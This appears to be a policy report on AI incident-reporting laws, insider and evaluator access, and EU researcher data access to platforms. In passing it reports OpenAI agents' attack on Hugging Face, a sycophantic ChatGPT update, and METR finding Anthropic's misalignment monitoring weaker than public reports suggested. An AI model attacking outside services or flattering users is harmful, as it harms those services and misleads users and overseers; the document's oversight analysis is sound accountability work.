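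Cruise's software caused the dragging, but people chose what to tell the regulators. The car's cameras had recorded what happened, so the omission came to light within weeks. A reporting law that required the raw video as well as a written account would have left less to the company's judgement. Having several agencies deal with Cruise also helped, because they could compare what they knew.

### The reporting laws for AI

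As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI: China, South Korea, California and the EU. New York followed a month later with the RAISE Act. The table lists the main duties in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the New York law.

| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
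| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of the largest "frontier" models | Large frontier developers |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national authority where the incident happened | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
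| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or less for deaths and the gravest incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| What the public sees | No routine publication | No routine publication | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | A yearly report from the office |
| Start | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | In effect December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

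Article 73 has two dates because in 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. For Article 55, a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Most of the large Western developers have signed at least the code's safety chapter, but Meta refused.

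The state laws may not last in their present form. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better and pointed to its support for SB 53.

### Applying the laws to thinly spread harm

Article 73 of the EU AI Act could apply to a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, and its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the model discriminated unlawfully, perhaps because the postcodes correlated with ethnicity, its provider would have to report it. A lender that noticed the problem would also have to tell the provider and the authorities.

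But the provider has to report only after it learns of the incident and finds at least a reasonable likelihood that its system was responsible. If nobody compares the refusals, the 15-day reporting period never begins. A company can therefore avoid the duty by not looking for patterns, unless the authorities find that it neglected the separate requirement to monitor its system after sale. Other failures fall outside Article 73. Social media moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the article would not have required Meta to report its wrongful bans.

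Article 55 fits chatbots better, because the code of practice covers serious harm to mental as well as physical health. OpenAI would need to find the relevant conversations and judge whether its model had contributed to the harm. The company's figures on suicidal users show that even its count of people in distress depends heavily on how it searches for them.

California's law is aimed at catastrophes. It covers incidents such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". This is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with biological weapons, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, its developer would probably not have to report any of them. New York's law has a shorter deadline but similar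 definitions, so it probably wouldn't require a report either.

SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public. This is an out-of-band channel, but it covers only the same critical incidents. The EU's route is broader, because anyone who believes that a company has breached the AI Act can complain to a national authority.

EU law on medical devices has a rule better suited to thinly spread harm. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in minor incidents, even if no single incident would be reportable. Suppose an AI company normally receives 100 complaints a month about wrong refusals. A new fault harms 1,000 people, and 5% of them complain, which raises the total to 150. Chance alone would produce a total that high in only a few months out of a million, so a similar rule for AI would require a report.

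The rule would still depend on the company's complaint channel. If a new spam filter began deleting half of all complaints in the same month, the company would record only 75, which would look like an improvement. An AI version of the rule would also have to require companies to report changes to their complaint systems.

### Protection for insiders

Employees can reveal what a company's official reports leave out, as the former Fujitsu employee Mr Roll did in the Horizon litigation. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool for insiders to report suspected breaches of the AI Act. They can write anonymously in any EU language, and the office can reply without learning who they are. Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act.

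SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can disclose catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or appropriate people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. However, a support worker who notices fifty matching complaints would usually fall outside these provisions. California's general whistleblower law might help, but mainly if the worker reasonably believed the company had broken the law.

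### Outside evaluators and the limits on what they publish

An outside evaluator can tell the public about internal evidence without asking an employee to take the risk of doing so. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has done this at Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions.

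METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. The public report therefore gave too favourable an impression of the monitoring, and only someone with access to the internal version could have pointed this out.

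METR called its review relatively lightweight because its staff had worked only from Anthropic's internal report and had not examined the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. METR says the company's comments led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains a review by Claude, the company's own model, but this does not replace an outside check.

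Later arrangements gave METR more access. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis but kept the right to remove confidential information.

It used that right in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected. Readers could see how much was missing but could not check the reasoning.

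Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies' staff, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has acknowledged the social ties. The lack of independent authority is the most serious objection, because an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to be cautious. METR has still criticized Anthropic's evidence bluntly, but with a legal right of access, its willingness to do so would depend less on the people involved.

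These assessments concern catastrophic risks, so they would not reveal a fault in credit scoring or account bans. But an evaluator with the same access could check how a company counts complaints and which ones its software discards.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three researchers published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI responded the next day.

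OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them in his work with other companies. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

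Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the policies that OpenAI says the researchers broke. A company can have a legitimate reason to limit what its staff share, even with an evaluator it invited. The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to evaluators, whatever the reason for them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the letter, in which the researchers said that the communications about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

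California's new protections might not have helped, because SB 53 does not list private evaluators among those who can receive protected disclosures from employees. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list. Before an investigation starts, companies and evaluators could also agree in writing on what staff may share and who decides in doubtful cases.

### Cost, legal exposure and over-reporting

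Confidential schemes need skilled staff. If the two NASA analysts who read each report had spent five minutes each on it, the first reading alone would have taken about 17,700 hours in 2023, or a year's work for about ten people. A scheme for ChatGPT could be of similar size, receiving 90,000 reports a year if one in 10,000 of its 900 million weekly users sent one annually. A government or a large company could afford this, but budgets may not keep up with demand. Linda Connell, then director of ASRS, told InvestigateWest that the scheme's funding had been flat since 1997 and that staff fully processed only about 20% of reports.

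Duplicate reporting duties add to companies' costs. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents. A common form sent to several recipients would reduce this burden and, as with FLARE-AI, give more than one body a copy.

The risk of lawsuits is harder to deal with. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that fear lawsuits may also write less down, leaving everyone with less evidence. But if reporting a harm protected a company from liability, the victims could lose their claim to compensation. ASRS avoids most of this conflict because its waiver covers regulatory penalties, not damages, and excludes accidents. An AI reporting scheme could likewise protect the employee who reports a fault without protecting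 the company that caused it.

Over-reporting is a risk when the threshold is low, because trivial complaints can bury serious ones. Sampling is a better solution than raising the threshold, which would remove many of the minor reports that reveal a thinly spread fault. If a scheme received 50 reports of the same fault and fully examined a random 20% of everything it received, it would examine about ten of them, and the chance of examining fewer than three would be about 1 in 800. NASA's analysts instead choose which reports to examine fully by their apparent importance. That suits aviation hazards, but for AI some of the selection should be random, because a complaint that looks minor may matter only as one of many about the same fault.

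## Legal access to platform data for outside researchers

Reporting duties usually begin only once a company has noticed a fault. A data-access mandate, which is a legal duty to give qualified outsiders data about a service, lets researchers look for faults that the company has missed or not disclosed. The best-developed example is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to supply data for research into "systemic risks" in the EU. These include illegal content and harm to elections, children, fundamental rights and people's mental or physical health.

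Wrongful account bans could qualify because they affect freedom of expression. A bank's credit-scoring model or Cursor's support bot would not, since neither belongs to a platform or search engine of that size.

### Public and non-public data

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), a guide from the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to get data:

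| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts and comments | Complaints sent to the platform, results of internal tests |
| Who qualifies | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profit groups | Independent researchers who also belong to a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
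| Speed | Without undue delay, and in real time where possible | Normally within 80 working days |
| Available since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |

Researchers could use public posts to count how many people describe the same fault. They would need non-public data to learn how many others complained only to the platform, or how many account bans the platform later reversed.

A platform decides on applications for its public data, including those from people who may want to expose its failures. A regulator cannot request public data on a researcher's behalf, according to *Article 40 DSA*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers who think a platform has wrongly refused them can tell a regulator or the Commission. The Commission uses these complaints to look for a wider breach rather than to rule on single refusals, so it too has to recognise a pattern in individual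 complaints.

### An application for TikTok's data

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe how one of the earliest applications for non-public data failed. After Romania's 2024 presidential election, they and a colleague wanted to study how paid promotion had spread political content on TikTok. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool had not reliably supplied, and for internal material, including posts users had reported. The reported posts would have shown outsiders part of what entered TikTok's own reporting channel.

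They applied through the EU's online portal on 28 October 2025, the day it became available. The team worked at Dutch universities and chose to apply to the Dutch regulator, which gave a non-binding opinion. The decision belonged to the Irish regulator because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. On 19 February 2026 it rejected the application, which had failed five of the seven conditions:

- The applicants had not proved that they belonged to a research organisation. They worked full-time at universities, but their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.
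- They had said too little about their independence from commercial interests.
- They had not shown that they could keep the data secure and confidential.
- They had not justified the data and the periods they asked for.
- They had not explained what they could publish without exposing personal data.

Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame for the refusal. They prepared the application like a bid for research funding, but it was a request for a legal order that a company could challenge in court. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. TikTok had no formal say at this stage, so the refusal is not an example of a platform blocking research.

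If the regulator had approved the application, four more steps would have followed:

1. The regulator sends TikTok a "reasoned request", which specifies the data, the date from which TikTok must provide it and the conditions of access.
2. TikTok has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, especially trade secrets.
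3. The regulator decides. TikTok can propose mediation, but the regulator does not have to take part or accept the result.
4. The researchers receive a copy of the data, or analyse it in a secure computing environment run by TikTok or a third party.

According to the law firm Matheson, a platform that thinks the researchers aren't entitled to any data may have to appeal through Ireland's separate procedure as soon as it receives the request. Court cases could therefore further delay the first successful applications.

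Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The applicants wanted to study risks such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access but that the process was improving (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a keynote that there was still no approval in mid-September (summarised in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

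The start has been slow partly because much of the work falls on a single regulator. Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Even if the regulator always met its deadline of 80 working days, a decision could take 16 weeks. ChatGPT's sycophantic update lasted about five days, and X restricted Grok's image editing within about two weeks. Vetted researchers could investigate such failures afterwards but could not warn of them while they were happening.

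### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. The fine was for three breaches: misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising repository and obstacles to researchers' access to public data (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The Commission did not publish the full decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives released it in late January 2026. Fabbri (2026) sets out the decision's evidence in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*.

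X approved no researchers' applications before 26 January 2024, and by May of that year it had rejected 95.8% of applications. Many applicants may have been unqualified, but X rejected some only because it said their work was not devoted solely to systemic risks in the EU, although the Commission thought it was. It rejected others only because they were based outside the EU, even when they were studying risks inside it. Successful applicants could collect a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of the monthly allowance under Twitter's old academic programme.

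The advertising repository is a public record that EU law requires, similar in purpose to Meta's Ad Library. Users of X's version had to choose one country, one advertiser and a time period. They could not search by an ad's content, so somebody investigating fake celebrity endorsements already had to know the advertiser's name.

Each report also took 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even if it was empty, because the software waited for 100 checks of two seconds each. A researcher would have needed 27 reports and 90 minutes to cover one advertiser in all 27 EU countries. Covering 1,000 advertisers one report at a time would have taken 1,500 hours.

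The repository was also incomplete. A French research institute compared it with ads that a sample of French users had seen in 2023 and 2024, and found that it contained only 58% of them. The Commission's own research supported this result. The Commission thought the likely cause was that X could not retrieve ads from suspended or deleted accounts.

If the missing ads came from suspended advertisers, they were probably not a random selection, since platforms suspend fraudulent advertisers more often than honest ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ads are scams, and the repository keeps 30 of the scams and 550 of the other 900. It then holds 58% of the ads, but scams make up only about 5% of what researchers can find, instead of 10%.

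The Commission found that X had built an artificial delay into the tool, but the missing ads may have been a side effect of how X stored data from closed accounts. Neither problem involved an AI model giving false information.

### X's appeal and its promised changes

X's parent company, X.AI Holdings, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the company's eight arguments. X.AI Holdings says the Commission read the rules on advertising and research too broadly and imposed duties that the rules do not contain. It also argues that the Commission relied on evidence it had not disclosed, wrongly held the parent company liable, and ignored the novelty of the alleged breaches when it set the fine.

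The argument about broad interpretation seems stronger for research data than for advertising. Article 39 of the Act explicitly requires a "searchable and reliable tool" that people can query by several criteria at once. Article 40(12) requires access to public data but does not mention quotas or bans on scraping, the automated collection of public pages. However the court rules, outsiders could in principle have repeated many of the Commission's tests.

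X nevertheless submitted a plan to comply, and the Commission accepted it in July 2026. X promised a faster repository, free access to public data and quicker decisions on applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* adds that people will be able to filter ads by content and targeting. X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes, and an outside auditor will then assess them.

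After the board of national regulators called the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit, the Commission clarified several points. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) points out that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining the phrase. The paper warns that an auditor could confirm that X has an application form and a fee waiver without checking whether the data is complete.

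### What Meta's and TikTok's tools leave out

The European Commission has also brought cases against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to data. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced the preliminary findings on 24 October 2025. The Commission objected to burdensome procedures and to tools that gave researchers incomplete or unreliable data. Meta denied any breach and said its changes met the law's requirements, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. TikTok said relaxing its safeguards would bring the Act into conflict with EU privacy law. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

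Approval rates alone do not show whether researchers get good data. Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications for public data while TikTok approved about three quarters, yet the Commission provisionally found TikTok in breach too.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured how much was missing from the tools that Meta and TikTok offer researchers. They used test accounts to record everything that Instagram's Explore feed sent them during the 2024 US election campaign and everything that TikTok's For You feed sent them during the 2025 German one, more than 4,000 posts in total. They then searched for those posts in the Meta Content Library and TikTok's Research API.

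Meta's tool excluded 49% of the Instagram posts because their authors had too few followers. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. The rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. Some of the unavailable posts had already received millions of views.

The tools also left out information about the posts they did include. TikTok's web page received 186 data fields with each post, but researchers could get only 32. The missing fields included moderation labels and signs that a platform had reduced a post's reach. Researchers could therefore study what people had posted but learned much less about how the platform had handled it.

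Restricting researchers to accounts above a minimum follower count is meant to protect the privacy of people with small audiences, who may not expect strangers to study their posts. But it also makes systematic failures harder to find, because most people harmed by a fault have few followers. If 50 users complained and 45 of them were below the minimum, a researcher would find at most five complaints.

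These results come from only two test accounts, which interacted mainly with political content. Bekavac and Mayer searched the official tools between March and June 2025, months after collecting some of the posts, so a few users may have deleted their posts in between. Meta and TikTok have since changed their tools. The figure for missing data fields also depends on a broad definition of public data, which includes information that a user's device receives but never displays.

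### Checking the data from outside

Under Article 40, the platform prepares the data, even when a regulator has ordered its release. Facebook once gave academics a dataset that omitted about half of its US users, apparently by mistake, and vetted researchers could also receive faulty data. They may not know what data to request, either. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described these as superficial.

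Outside researchers can compare the official data with material they have collected themselves:

- **Donated data.** Volunteers share what a platform showed them, through a browser extension or a copy of their own records. They are not a random sample, and some posts may disappear before anyone collects them.
- **Test accounts.** Researchers record a feed as it arrives, so later deletions do not matter. The accounts may not behave like real users, and a few of them cannot represent millions of people.
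- **Scraping.** A program can collect far more public posts than volunteers or test accounts can, but it cannot see private complaints or posts that the platform has already removed.

As with the company's and the charity's lists of complaints, researchers can estimate how much the official data leaves out by checking what share of independently collected posts it contains. Comparing that share for complaints and for other posts can reveal selective losses. Suppose researchers collect 100 complaints about a fault and 100 ordinary posts as they are published. If the official tool contains 80 of the ordinary posts but only 50 of the complaints, the gap is far too large to be chance. The platform might have deleted complaints deliberately, its spam filter might have removed them, or the complainants might have had fewer followers. Comparing accounts with similar numbers of followers would test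 the last explanation. Distinguishing between the other two would require the platform's moderation records, which are non-public data.

Researchers cannot scrape complaints that people sent privately, but volunteers' receipts can again help to show whether such complaints are missing from the dataset.

### Lawsuits over independent collection

Researchers who collect their own data may break a platform's terms of service. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that later counted Grok's sexualised images. The center had published reports about hate speech on the platform. X accused it of scraping posts and of using another organisation's login to obtain data from Brandwatch, a social media analytics company. X claimed the resulting loss of advertisers cost it tens of millions of dollars.

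In March 2024 the US judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. Because the ruling depended largely on X's attempt to recover losses caused by the center's publications, it does not give researchers a general right to scrape. In an earlier dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, a US appeals court held that scraping public pages probably did not break the federal anti-hacking law, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

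The risk can deter research even when a platform would lose in court, since a small group may not be able to afford the defence. The Commission's decision against X reduces this risk in the EU. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision means that platforms cannot use contracts to ban eligible researchers from scraping. X has promised to change its terms accordingly, but Bekavac and Palmieri note that it did not promise to refrain from blocking scrapers by technical means.

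Researchers can also take platforms to court. Some have won access to X's data through a German case, but Peers (2026) writes in *Digital Services Act* that courts have not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the Act themselves.

### ChatGPT and AI search

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first standalone AI service under the Commission's direct supervision (Brandstätter and Tar, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook*, 2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). The company has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026).

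The EU's Digital Services Act has no category for large AI services, so a chatbot has to qualify as a search engine or a platform. Lawyers had debated whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it should, because classification should depend on what the service does for users. A chatbot is covered only if it is part of a designated service or the Commission designates it separately. Google Search and Bing were already designated, so their AI summaries are probably covered.

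Researchers will learn little about ChatGPT from the rules on public data because its conversations are private. Vetted researchers could ask for more useful information, such as how many accounts showed signs of suicidal intent over a year and how many real cases OpenAI's detector misses. The Act lists serious harm to mental well-being as a risk.

OpenAI could object in at least two ways. It could argue that its designation as a search engine does not cover conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web. It could also say that it has never measured how many cases its detector misses, so the figure does not exist. Researchers would then have to request a large sample of conversations and measure the miss rate themselves, which would be much more intrusive.

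The Commission designated Reddit on the same day. That designation could matter as much for detecting ChatGPT's failures, because users compared their experiences with the chatbot on Reddit in April 2025 and OpenAI does not run the site.

### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Platforms have argued that their data is highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell data to paying customers. X, for example, offered access to posts for $5,000 a month, so it can hardly argue that they are too sensitive for researchers. But this argument does not cover private messages or user complaints, which can contain medical details, intimate pictures or the names of abuse victims. Goanta and Iamnitchi support strict safeguards for such data, even though those safeguards were part of the reason their own application failed.

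A secure computing environment can protect people's privacy without preventing research. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) reports that TikTok's version lets researchers analyse content made by minors, which its ordinary research tool excludes. However, a platform that runs the environment may be able to see what researchers are looking for, as Meta could when regulators searched its Ad Library. An environment run by a third party would avoid this. Whoever runs the environment, Coimisiún na Meán does not let vetted researchers share the data with journal reviewers, so reviewers have to accept some of the findings without checking them against the data.

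The security objection is strongest for spam and fraud detection, because criminals who knew exactly how a filter worked could evade it. Giving a few vetted researchers confidential access is less risky than publication, though someone could still leak the details. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says that commercial concerns such as trade secrets should normally change how researchers get the data rather than automatically block access. In August 2026, X published the weights in its feed's scoring formula after withholding them for security reasons, so companies can sometimes release more than they first say.

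### Britain and the United States

Britain has no working equivalent of Article 40. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers require platforms to give researchers data about online safety, but researchers can't get data this way until ministers write the detailed rules. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) reports that an expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still faced significant barriers. Boutopoulou (2026), who was lead author on the taskforce's report, gives a practical reason for improving access in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Meta has agreed to new protections for American teenagers, and the British government expects similar ones. Outsiders will need data to establish whether these protections work.

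The United States has no federal law of this kind either. Senators announced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2021 and first introduced it in 2022. It would have created a system for approving research projects, but Congress has not passed it. American researchers can apply under Article 40 because it does not require them to live in the EU. But their project has to concern risks in the EU, so a study of a fault that affected only Americans would not qualify.
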